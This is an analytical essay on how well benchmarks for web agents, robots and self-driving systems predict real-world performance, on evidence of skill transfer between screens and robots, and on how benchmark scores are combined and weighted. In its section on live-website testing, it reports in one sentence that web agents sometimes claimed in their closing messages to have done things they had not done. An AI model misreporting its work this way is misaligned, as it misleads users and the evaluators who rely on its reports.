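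Automation can also reduce the labor that physical trials require. *AutoEval* describes a system that runs trials on real robots with over 99% less human time, and its rankings hardly differ from those of conventional trials. Physical tests can also be incomplete. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to compare policies for RoboArena often did not complete all their assigned evaluations.

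### From recorded drives to public roads

Driving researchers have tried to keep the real images of a recording while testing what a planner does after a mistake. NAVSIM v2 does this with a second stage, in which the agent plans again from synthetic images of nearby positions. A planner that drifts to the right must then plan from a view too far to the right, which nuScenes never includes. But the evaluation ends after the second plan, so small errors can't build up over a minute of driving.

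In Bench2Drive, a driving agent's errors can build up because the simulated car drives the whole route. But the images are computer-generated and the other drivers are simulated. Bench2Drive also has a traffic situation in every 150 metres, so its success rate does not show how often a car would fail on an ordinary trip. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to weight each situation by how often it occurs on real roads.

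Researchers can apply the correlation and rank violation measures from the robot example to driving. They can run a set of planners through an open-loop test, NAVSIM v2 and Bench2Drive, then compare the first two sets of results with those from Bench2Drive. If one of the first two tests, which need less computation, ranks the planners correctly, developers can use it for daily work and save the full simulation for the final candidates. This comparison would not validate either test for public roads, because Bench2Drive is also a simulator.

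Checking whether simulator scores predict crashes on the road requires several driving systems with both a simulator score and a crash rate. Waymo's road record provides a crash rate for one system, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation, and other companies don't publish the mileage needed to work out theirs. Even with ten systems, common crashes would dominate the result, and the simulator could still be wrong about rare fatal ones.

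### Testing on live websites

Web researchers have the easiest access to real conditions, since anyone can send an agent to a public website. Xue and colleagues say they still needed to build a new benchmark because tests on saved pages, such as the original Mind2Web, do not let an agent explore. The saved copy contains only parts of each site, and the agent has to follow the recorded path. Saved tasks also go out of date. Of 650 tasks that Xue and colleagues sampled from Mind2Web, 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated solution.

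Xue and colleagues' benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The search-only agent completed 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including about half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. For the main experiment, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%, while the other four agents completed between 28% and 31%. One of these four was Browser Use, whose developers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager.

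The harder tasks and the ban on Google explain part of that fall, but the choice of judge also matters. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's closing message, and agents sometimes reported doing things they had not done. Xue and colleagues' judge, WebJudge, does not use this message. It has a language model list the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, then uses these and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

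With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. That gap is smaller than the 14.3% disagreement rate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For Operator, people counted 184 successes in 300 runs and WebJudge counted 175, nine fewer. But the two disagreed on 49 runs, so WebJudge must have passed about 20 failures and failed about 29 successes. Its totals are therefore more reliable than its verdicts on single runs.

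WebJudge's errors also differ between agents. Operator scored 5 points higher than Claude Computer Use 3.7 when humans graded the results, but 11 points higher when WebJudge did.

These agents date from early 2025. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University now keeps two leaderboards for the benchmark, one scored by human judges and one by WebJudge, and both require agents to start from the specified website. The top score on Princeton's leaderboard for the same benchmark is 42.3%, below Operator's 61%. The two results come from different agents, harnesses and evaluation procedures, so the gap doesn't show that agents have become worse.

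Online-Mind2Web also differs from real use by design. Its developers left out sites that block automated visitors, although real users may well need those sites, and banned a search engine that real users would be happy for the agent to use. The score is good evidence of how well an agent navigates websites that admit agents. To predict how often an agent will satisfy its user, the test would have to include the blocked sites and allow the search engine.

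### Demonstrations and deployment

Companies often demonstrate robots in videos, which may show one success out of many attempts. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) of Epoch AI collected the public evidence on 14 robot tasks and placed each on a five-stage scale.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
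| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks are in commercial use or on trial with real users. Of the 11 object-handling tasks, only warehouse picking is. Rivière and Denain say this is because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off its path without harm, but it cannot pick up a glass if its gripper is 10 centimetres off.

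The other main obstacle is transfer to new objects and places, which demonstrations rarely show. The company Physical Intelligence has filmed a robot unlocking a door with a key. The robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on that lock. This would resemble the LIBERO models that reached for an object's usual position in simulation.

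The lock-and-key task is one of a set of household challenges that a roboticist designed to be beyond current robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He explains that a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these challenges at about 52%. The robots showed much sooner than expected that such tasks are possible, but a household could not rely on them at that rate and might have to supply new recordings for its own lock.

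Laundry folding is an example of a task with stronger evidence. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to them, and the company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of them met the quality standard. The first result is evidence that the skill transfers to new items and homes, and the second that a robot can sustain the work for months. Neither result covers folding a family's mixed laundry every day, so the task stays at the third stage.

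Commercial use is good evidence that a robot is worth its cost in one place, but its success may depend largely on that place. Amazon's Vulcan picks many kinds of items from shelves in an area without people, and it calls for a person when it can't handle something. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for over six months, and people take over by remote control in many unusual cases. To judge how well such a robot works by itself, an evaluator needs to know how often people step in.

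Many of the figures come from the companies, and Rivière and Denain sometimes infer reliability from a service having kept running. The classifications date from February 2026, so some tasks may now merit a higher one. Rivière and Denain also find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but this matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few owners will mind if the laundry takes all afternoon while they are out.

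### How long a check stays valid

A test that predicted real use last year may not do so now, for reasons that differ by domain. On the web, sites change and tasks stop working. Xue and colleagues have promised to replace broken Online-Mind2Web tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, so scores from different years may come from partly different tasks as well as redesigned sites. An evaluator who wants to measure progress should rerun the old agent on the same day as the new one.

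A gripper that has worn loose or a camera that someone has bumped can lower a robot's score even when its policy hasn't changed. The evaluator can detect this by keeping one old policy as a reference and running it before and after every series of trials. If the reference policy's success rate has dropped, the hardware or the scene has probably changed, and the other results from that series are doubtful.

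Checking whether a test predicts how a car will drive on public roads takes a long time, because evidence about serious crashes builds up over tens or hundreds of millions of miles. Developers keep updating their software during that time, so much of a company's record may come from versions no longer in use. Simulators can test each new version within days, but only against dangers that someone has already thought of or met on the road.

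## Testing what transfers between screens and bodies

When people say that skills transfer from screens to robots, they may mean that training a model on websites or games makes it better at handling objects, that a model's web score predicts its robot score, or that one agent can look up a recipe online and then cook the dish. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

They also need different experiments. To test the effect of training, researchers compare two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on the digital data. To test whether scores in one domain predict scores in the other, they need results from many models in both. To test whether an agent can combine the two kinds of work, they need tasks that it can finish only by doing both.

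Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, also warn against assuming that a model can transfer between domains because the method behind it works in both. Developers may have fine-tuned one copy of the model on household data and another on web data. Even if each copy does well in its own domain, that doesn't show that either can do the other's job.

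### Does screen training improve robot control?

To test cleanly whether digital data helps a model control a robot, researchers can train two copies of the model on the same robot demonstrations. Before that, one copy should train on digital data, such as screen recordings with the clicks and keystrokes people made. The other should train for just as long on something else, such as the same recordings with the actions shuffled, so that additional training alone can't explain why the first copy controls the robot better. Researchers should also repeat the whole procedure several times, because random choices during training affect the result.

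Gato (2022), an early system from DeepMind, was a single network that played games, controlled robots and performed other tasks. It showed that one network can learn many skills, but not that learning one skill improves another.

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining on computer games, which take less work to collect data from than robots do. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in a month, while a robot data set of similar size took 50 people at 13 institutions a year. Choi and colleagues used 259 hours from 20 games. They also trained a model to infer a player's keystrokes and mouse movements from video alone, and used it to label 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube. A small vision-language model with a billion parameters learned to predict the players' actions before it trained on robot data. The baseline was the same model without pretraining on games.

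| Test | No games | Recorded games | Recorded games and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Physical arm, one task | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

The LIBERO gain is large, but more than 80% of it comes from the suite of long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. On the other three suites, the baseline already succeeded at least 93% of the time. On the physical arm, the gain is three more successes in 30 trials, which could easily be chance. The navigation percentages correspond to 113 and 125 successes in 150 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about −1 to 17 percentage points.

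Choi and colleagues do not describe a baseline with an equal amount of other training. The YouTube version is a partial substitute, since it had more training than the version with recorded games alone. It did worse on LIBERO, so more training doesn't automatically raise the score. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise human recordings, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from variety. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

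Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, trained a newer robotics model on 223 hours of the same human recordings. It learned to predict the player's next actions and what the screen would show over the following second. The researchers then fine-tuned this model and a copy without the game training on LIBERO. The copy succeeded in 1,718 of 2,000 episodes (85.9%), and the game-trained model succeeded in 1,811 (90.55%).

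Luck in individual episodes can't plausibly explain a gain of that size. Luck in training might explain it, because Shan and colleagues pretrained on the games only once. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, a 2024 study of a model called GEA, reports three training runs that differed only in their random seeds, with success at picking up objects ranging from 46.5 to 53.0%. An average over four LIBERO suites should vary less than that. Shan and colleagues also point out that their comparison cannot separate the effect of the game data from that of the 12,400 additional training updates.

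The two studies differ on which tasks games help most. In *D2E*, long tasks gained most. In the newer study, long tasks gained only 2.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the suite that varies the layout of the scene and 6.8 for the suite that varies the objects. Twenty-four individual tasks improved, 10 got worse and six stayed the same. Placing two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 successes in 50 attempts, but putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. If games taught one general skill, such as planning many steps ahead, the gains should have been more consistent.

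*From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) has a better control. It tests a component that learns from games both where to touch an object and what state to bring it to next. A physical humanoid robot succeeded in 41 of 60 trials with this component and 30 without it. When the component had no game training, the robot succeeded in only 28, so the benefit came from the games and not from a larger system. The players used their bare hands instead of a mouse and keyboard, so the result is fairly good evidence that recordings of hands help a robot, but it provides little evidence about transfer from screens.

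None of these three studies trained on web browsing. The recorder used for *D2E* can capture browsing, but Choi and colleagues chose games because they are varied and raise fewer privacy problems.

### Mixing screenshots with robot data

*Magma* (2025) describes a model trained on about 2.7 million screenshots of web and phone interfaces and 970,000 robot recordings. Its developers trained several versions and tested them on SIMPLER's two simulated robot set-ups without further fine-tuning.

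| Training data | Bridge robot | Google robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robots only | 22.2% | 35.7% |
| Robots and screenshots | 17.5% | 31.5% |
| Robots, screenshots and videos | 17.7% | 37.5% |
| The same, with marks and traces | 35.4% | 52.3% |

Adding screenshots made robot control worse. The developers had expected this, because the two tasks use very different images and outputs. Web tasks require a position on the screen, while robot control requires seven numbers for the arm's movement. On web tasks, the model became better at finding a described element on a page (89.1%, up from 68.5%) but much worse at choosing the element for an action (21.4%, down from 58.3%).

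The developers then gave the data a common format. They put numbered marks on buttons in screenshots and on moving points in robot images and videos, so the model always had to pick a mark. For robots and videos, it also had to predict each mark's path, called a trace, over the next few frames. Robot scores rose well above those of the version trained only on robot data.

*Magma* provides direct evidence that a careless mixture does harm, but only weak evidence that screenshots can help a robot once the format is right. It doesn't test a model trained on robot data with marks and traces but without screenshots. Screenshots are separate still images, so traces don't apply to them, and the improvement could come entirely from better labels on the robot data and videos.

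The GEA study used a fairer training budget. It compared a small model trained on robot, game, navigation and phone data together with copies trained on one domain each for the same number of updates. The model trained on the mixture did better on all five tests. On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, success rose from 35.5% to 48.0%, but the other gains were at most 2.6 points and could partly be chance. Some models trained on only two domains did worse than models trained on one. Most of the mixture came from robots and games, so the phone data may not have contributed to the CALVIN gain.

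Together, these experiments make it likely that some interactive digital data, mainly from games, can help a robot model that is later trained on robot demonstrations. They don't show that learning to use websites helps a robot.

### The missing test for driving

Researchers could also test whether a driving model benefits from starting with weights trained on text and images from the web. They would train three copies of one network on the same drives, starting one from random weights, another from weights trained on images alone, and the third from weights trained on images and text. Any claim about web agents would require a fourth copy that starts from weights trained on images, text and recorded browsing.

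All copies should then drive the same closed-loop routes, because a model can do well on nuScenes without cameras. Comparing two published driving models, one built on a language model and one not, isn't enough, because they usually also differ in size, sensors and training data.

Bench2Drive's 220 routes could reveal a difference of about 13 percentage points between two copies with success rates near 50%. Detecting a smaller difference would require more routes, or comparing the copies route by route. The evaluator should also report how long each copy takes per frame, since the CARLA simulator can be paused while a model computes, even if that model would be too slow for a real road.

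The game studies come closest to such a test, but they are still not very close. The recordings in *D2E* include Euro Truck Simulator 2 and Grand Theft Auto V, and the CANVAS navigation test includes a simulated street. On that street, the model trained without game data succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, and the versions trained with it succeeded in 27 and 28. The baseline left almost no room for improvement, and following a route through a quiet simulation is much easier than driving in traffic. The experiments below clearly show that web pretraining helps robot arms. It may well help cars too, but that is an inference from a different body and task.

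### Do web scores predict robot scores?

ICLWorld tests the same models on computer and robot tasks through one interface, so its scores are a natural starting point. The table ranks the six models by their success rates with text rules. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 both scored zero on robot tasks, so each is ranked 5.5 there, the average of fifth and sixth place.

| Model | Computer rank | Robot rank |
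|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation between these ranks, calculated with the Pearson formula to handle ties, is about 0.55. With video rules, it is 0.81. For six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so either result could be due to chance.

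The positive correlation depends entirely on the two leading models. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.63 with text rules. Four models are too few to show that web skill harms robot skill, and their robot scores rest on few completed tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came third by completing 6 of 50 tasks, and with video rules it completed only two. The scores support the modest conclusion that the two models far ahead on computers are also far ahead on robots, and that the computer score is a poor guide to the robot score among the rest.

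Even a strong correlation across many models would not prove that the domains share a skill. Children with larger feet read better because they are older. Newer and larger models likewise tend to do better at almost everything, so web and robot scores can rise together even if nothing learned on websites helps with robots. The GEA study illustrates how scale could do this. Larger base models did better across its tests, while models of similar size from different families performed about equally well.

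A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable explains. If *r*_wr is the correlation between web and robot scores, and *r*_wd and *r*_rd are their correlations with release date, then

partial correlation = (*r*_wr − *r*_wd × *r*_rd) / √( (1 − *r*_wd²) × (1 − *r*_rd²) )

If web and robot scores have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. Most of the apparent link would then come from both scores improving over time. Detecting a partial correlation that small would take around 175 independent models, many more than anyone is likely to test on robots.

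Comparing models that are already similar is more practical. An evaluator could take pairs of models of the same size, from the same developer and year, and check whether the one with the higher web score also has the higher robot score. Or a developer could train one model further on web skills and retest it on robots, alongside a control model given an equal amount of other training. The extra training changes web skill directly, so scale and date can't explain the result.

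In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with general vision-language skills instead of web skills. They turned nine openly available models into robot controllers, adding less than 1% new parameters to each, and trained them all on robot data in the same way. Pretrained models consistently did better than models trained from scratch, but a model's general test scores predicted its robot performance poorly. In some environments, Kosmos-2, which specialises in locating objects in images, beat the generally stronger Qwen2.5-VL. Extra training on skills that seem useful for robots, such as pointing at objects or estimating depth, did not reliably help.

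Most of the models in that study had between 1 and 10 billion parameters. A narrow range of models weakens any correlation, just as height predicts little about performance within a professional basketball team, so general scores may still distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one. For a developer choosing among similar models, a small robot test is a better guide than a web or question-answering leaderboard.

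### Combining web and physical work in one task

An agent that can use a website and work in a kitchen might still fail to follow an online recipe in that kitchen. *Embodied Web Agents* (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of about 1,500 tasks to test this. The physical side consists of simulated kitchens and street-level photographs of four American cities, and the digital side has five websites, including a recipe site, a shop and a map. The agent works on one side at a time and needs a separate command to switch.

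In a cooking task, for example, the agent reads a step of the recipe, switches to the kitchen, slices the apple and goes back for the next step. If an ingredient is missing, the agent has to order it online. The kitchen accepts commands such as "slice" and "cook" that complete an entire operation, and another command takes the agent straight to an object. The benchmark therefore tests coordination and planning but hardly tests precise movement.

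The table shows success rates for the best model on each type of task. The best model was GPT-4o for cooking and GPT-4o-mini for the others. The cooking agent received text descriptions instead of images.

| Task type | Number of tasks | Whole task | Web part | Physical part | People, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 144 | 34.7% | 69.4% | 48.6% | 90.3% |
| Shopping | 216 | 25.5% | 39.4% | 34.3% | 92.6% |
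| Travelling | 110 | 30.9% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 91.8% |
| Cooking | 911 | 6.4% | 57.1% | 10.5% | 77.1% |

A further 142 tasks ask the agent to work out where it is. Agents that could walk around and search the web did better than models that saw only fixed images. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, named the right city 85% of the time as an agent and 73% from fixed images. Since the agents gained both abilities at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the web contributed. Hong and colleagues observed that even useless search results sometimes helped, perhaps because writing a query made the agent reason more carefully.

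Errors in moving between the websites and the kitchen made up 66.6% of GPT-4o's cooking failures, compared with 14.6% for errors within the kitchen and 8.0% for errors on the websites. In the most common problem, at 23.6%, the agent stayed in the kitchen repeating irrelevant actions and never returned to the recipe. In 13.2% of failures it clicked through the recipe without cooking anything, and in 16.7% it switched back and forth without doing anything useful. In another 11.8%, its action did not match the instruction, such as slicing lettuce when the recipe called for an apple.

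Hong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty lies in integrating the two domains. The success rates don't clearly support this, because the agent completed the combined tasks at least as often as its success rates on the separate parts would predict. If success in the kitchen were independent of success on the website, the agent would complete 57.1% × 10.5%, or 6.0%, of the cooking tasks. It completed 6.4%. For navigation, the predicted rate is 33.8% and the actual rate is 34.7%. For shopping, the actual rate is nearly twice the predicted one.

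The two findings may be compatible, because the score for the physical part appears to come from the same combined runs. An agent that forgets to return to the recipe also leaves the dish unfinished, so a coordination error counts as a failure in the kitchen. The categories are also debatable. Slicing the wrong vegetable might be a failure to connect the website with the kitchen, or an ordinary mistake that the agent would also make with a printed recipe.

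As a control to help settle this, the evaluator could put the full recipe in the agent's instructions and have it only cook. The main obstacle would be coordination if the agent's success rate rose from 10% to 60%, and the kitchen tasks themselves if it stayed near 10%.

The models in this benchmark are also old, and newer ones may get stuck in such loops much less often. ICLWorld tests models from 2026 in both domains, but it doesn't answer the question because Liu and colleagues included no task that combines computer and robot use. High scores in its two halves can't replace a combined test because, as Chen and colleagues argue in their survey of computer-use and robot agents, strong components do not by themselves make a coherent physical agent.

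### Which abilities carry over

The evidence of transfer is strongest for recognising objects. GEA's developers took copies of one small network that differed in which parts were already trained on web data, then trained them all on the same examples of games, robots and phone use. The table shows three of the tests. The phone score is the share of steps that match a recording, so it is an open-loop result.

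| Parts pretrained on web data | Picking up objects | CALVIN | Using a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Language only | 9.5% | 0.0% | 26.4% |
| Vision only | 34.5% | 13.0% | 28.3% |
| Both, trained together | 57.0% | 48.0% | 50.5% |

Pretrained vision helped on all three tests, but pretrained language alone helped only on the phone test. The full model did far better than either part, probably because it had already learned to connect words with images. In *VLM4VLA*, however, robots performed well only when the vision component kept learning from robot data, and vision remained the main weakness. Pretraining therefore provides a good starting point, which comes from images and text on the web rather than from practice at using websites.

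There is moderate evidence that the ability to follow instructions transfers. In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra nearly always identified the rule from a video of human hands, although it then had to use a simulated arm. When it watched a demonstration by the simulated robot instead, it completed only one more of the 17 tasks, so its understanding carried over from hands to a robot. However, further training can weaken this ability, as it did in the LIBERO models that ignored blank or altered instructions. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) describes a test that keeps the arm's movement the same and varies only the meaning of the instruction, so a failure is more likely to come from misunderstanding the instruction than from poor control of the arm.

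There is less evidence that planning carries over. The navigation gain from YouTube gameplay fits the idea, but it was only 12 more successes in 150 runs. GPT-4o met about 40% of the requirements in the cooking tasks, so it could carry out parts of a plan. However, it often lost track of which environment it needed next. These results come from weak models, and nobody seems to have repeated the combined test with the models that now complete long desktop tasks.

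Precise movement appears to carry over least. The models in *D2E* and its successor learned to move a robot arm from robot demonstrations, not from the earlier game training, because keystrokes and mouse movements don't correspond to motor commands. Even practice in one simulated environment may not help much in others. After the GEA model practised three kinds of task by trial and error, its success at picking up objects rose from 60.5% to 82.5%, but its average on unpractised tasks rose by only one point and its score on Atari games fell.

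There is hardly any evidence on whether quick reactions transfer from screens to bodies. Fast games might teach quick reactions that web pages can't, but ICLWorld pauses while the model computes, and Embodied Web Agents has no moving traffic. To test this, researchers would have to compare models with and without game training on a task that doesn't pause, such as catching a rolling ball or braking for a pedestrian.

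## Combining scores and judging a published claim

Benchmark developers often average an agent's results from several domains into one number, even though there is little evidence that web skill and robot skill are the same thing. That number depends on how much weight each domain gets. Claude Opus 5.5 would score 64% on ICLWorld if we pooled all 160 tasks, 110 of which are computer tasks, but 54% if we gave its computer and robot scores equal weight.

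### How the number of items sets the weights

*Dual Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests ten combinations of model and harness on 1,088 items in physical, digital, social and scientific domains. The items fall into 15 categories, and each category has a score from 0 to 100. The overall result is

Index = Σ *n* × *s* / 1,088

where *n* is the number of items in a category and *s* is the model's score there. Physical items make up 48.16% of the Index, digital items 23.44%, social items 18.38% and scientific items 10.02%. These weights follow from how many items the developers collected in each domain, and they don't reflect how important the domains are.

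The table shows five of the models. The domain scores are calculated from the published category scores, and ranks among all ten models are in brackets.

| Model | Physical | Digital | Social | Scientific | Index | Equal domain weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.6 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 50.6 | 31.3 (1) | 32.5 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.3 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 42.2 | 20.7 (2) | 22.7 (3) |
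| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.2 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 24.5 | 20.1 (3) | 20.8 (5) |
| Kimi K3 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 19.7 | 34.0 | 19.8 (5) | 21.5 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.9 | 11.0 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 18.3 (6) | 23.2 (2) |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves from sixth to second when all four domains are weighted equally, because its weak physical score counts for less and its strong scientific score counts for more. It also benefits from an unusually high score of 43.9 on 56 items about managing water, soil and climate resources, which come from only 11 templates. No other model scored above 12.9 on these items, and with a score of 12.9 DeepSeek would be fourth under equal weights.

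None of this helps someone compare digital tasks with physical ones. If we average only the physical and digital scores, DeepSeek comes seventh. GPT-6 Astra's first place is much more secure, because it leads in every domain except the social one. It would lose first place only if social items made up more than 60% of the total.

No set of weights is neutral. A company choosing an agent could weight each domain by the share of its work there, or by how serious failures there would be. A benchmark developer with no particular use in mind can publish the domain scores and show whether the ranking changes under a second set of weights.

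### What a domain score contains

A domain's name can give a poor idea of what its items test. In 282 of Dual Exam's 524 physical items, the model must work out which of five types of agent could travel through a building and by what route. In another 170, it must sort shuffled video clips into two tasks and put them in order. Thirty more involve planning household actions. Only 42 involve manipulating objects, so GPT-6 Astra scores 34.6 in the physical domain despite scoring 7.1 on manipulation.

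In Dual Exam, the best score for operating desktop applications (5.6) is lower than the best score for manipulation (9.5), contrary to the common assumption that digital tasks are easy for AI and physical ones hard. Best scores also vary widely within the digital domain, reaching 29.6 on websites, 42.9 on phones and 47.1 in games.

This is a good reason to doubt the simple account, but it doesn't support the opposite one. The manipulation score of 9.5% is four of 42 tasks, so its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 22%, and its lead over desktop work could be due to chance. The two best scores came from different models, GPT-5.6 Sol in manipulation and GPT-6 Astra in desktop applications. Nobody matched the desktop and manipulation tasks for difficulty, either.

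The Index also combines items scored either 0 or 100 with items that earn partial credit, so an Index of 31.3 doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra completed 31.3% of the items. Ten of the scientific items are decision points derived from code-repair tasks, which may give those tasks some extra weight.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

An average is fair only if every model takes the same tests. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can compare candidates who took different ones. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adapts it to AI by treating each task as an exam question and each system as a candidate. In its basic three-parameter form,

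*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *c* is the probability of succeeding by guessing. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the task separates weaker systems from stronger ones. If guessing never succeeds and ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape as the curve in item response theory, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the systems' own results, so it doesn't need human times.

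Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

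Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

An invented example shows how the method links two domains. Suppose all slopes are 1 and a web test has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on it and model B scores 50%, which gives them capabilities of 1 and 0. Model B also scores 27% on a robot test, so that test must have difficulty 1. The method then predicts that model A would score 50% on the robot test, although A has never taken it.

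The comparison between the two domains depends on model B, because it took both tests. If no model had, we could raise the robot test's difficulty and all the robot systems' capabilities by the same amount, however large, without changing any predicted robot score, so we couldn't use the data to compare the two domains. If the robot test's slope is also unknown, at least two models have to take both tests, and a third is needed to check whether the link holds. To make such links more reliable, Ho and colleagues exclude models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

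Even a well-measured link between benchmarks predicts scores poorly when the domains require separate skills. For example, if a robot-only system scores 73% on the robot test, the formula assigns it a capability of 2 and predicts a score of 88% on the web test, even though the system may be unable to open a web page.

Ho and colleagues found milder cases of the same problem in real data. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which also requires understanding images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which two factors together explain most of the variation in scores. One roughly matches their single measure of capability. The other, which its discoverer calls "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

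The remedy is to give each model separate abilities for the web and for robots. But each ability then has its own arbitrary zero, so we can't subtract one from the other to tell whether a model is better at the web than at robots. That comparison requires an outside reference point in both domains, such as human performance on the same tasks.

Weighting also remains a problem because Ho and colleagues use one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. It would probably also overestimate the difficulty of robot tests on which most models score close to zero.

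### A published table with both domains

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". The following scores are from the comparison table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline set, partial score | RoboDojo Sim | Difference |
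|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 64.9% | 24.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 27.6% | 55.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 39.4% | 47.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 29.8% | 49.7 points |

We need to know what the tests measure before we can conclude from this that AI is better with computers than with robots, that robots are catching up, or that we will soon have household robots.

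The OSWorld score gives credit for parts of a task and covers only an offline subset of the benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe the robot test (this is a different group from the other teams led by a Chen in earlier sections). Its simulated part has 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | Coping with new backgrounds, lighting, objects and up to 25 items of clutter |
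| Memory | 6 | Picking an object that matches one seen earlier on a conveyor belt |
| Long tasks | 8 | Sorting several objects into their places |
| Precision | 8 | Inserting tubes into narrow holes |
| Open | 8 | Using familiar skills for goals that were not in the training tasks |

The standard procedure runs each task 50 times, or 2,100 episodes in total, and reports both a success rate and an average score that includes partial progress. The overall result is the mean of the five group results, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalisation task.

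According to a footnote to Anthropic's table, the company ran RoboDojo internally and used each model's highest available effort setting. The launch text, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds that the other frontier models used the same harness. The robot column is therefore a fair basis for comparing the models, although a harness that Anthropic developed or tuned with its own models might suit those models better. The table labels the OSWorld score as partial but not the RoboDojo score, so the RoboDojo score may be a success rate.

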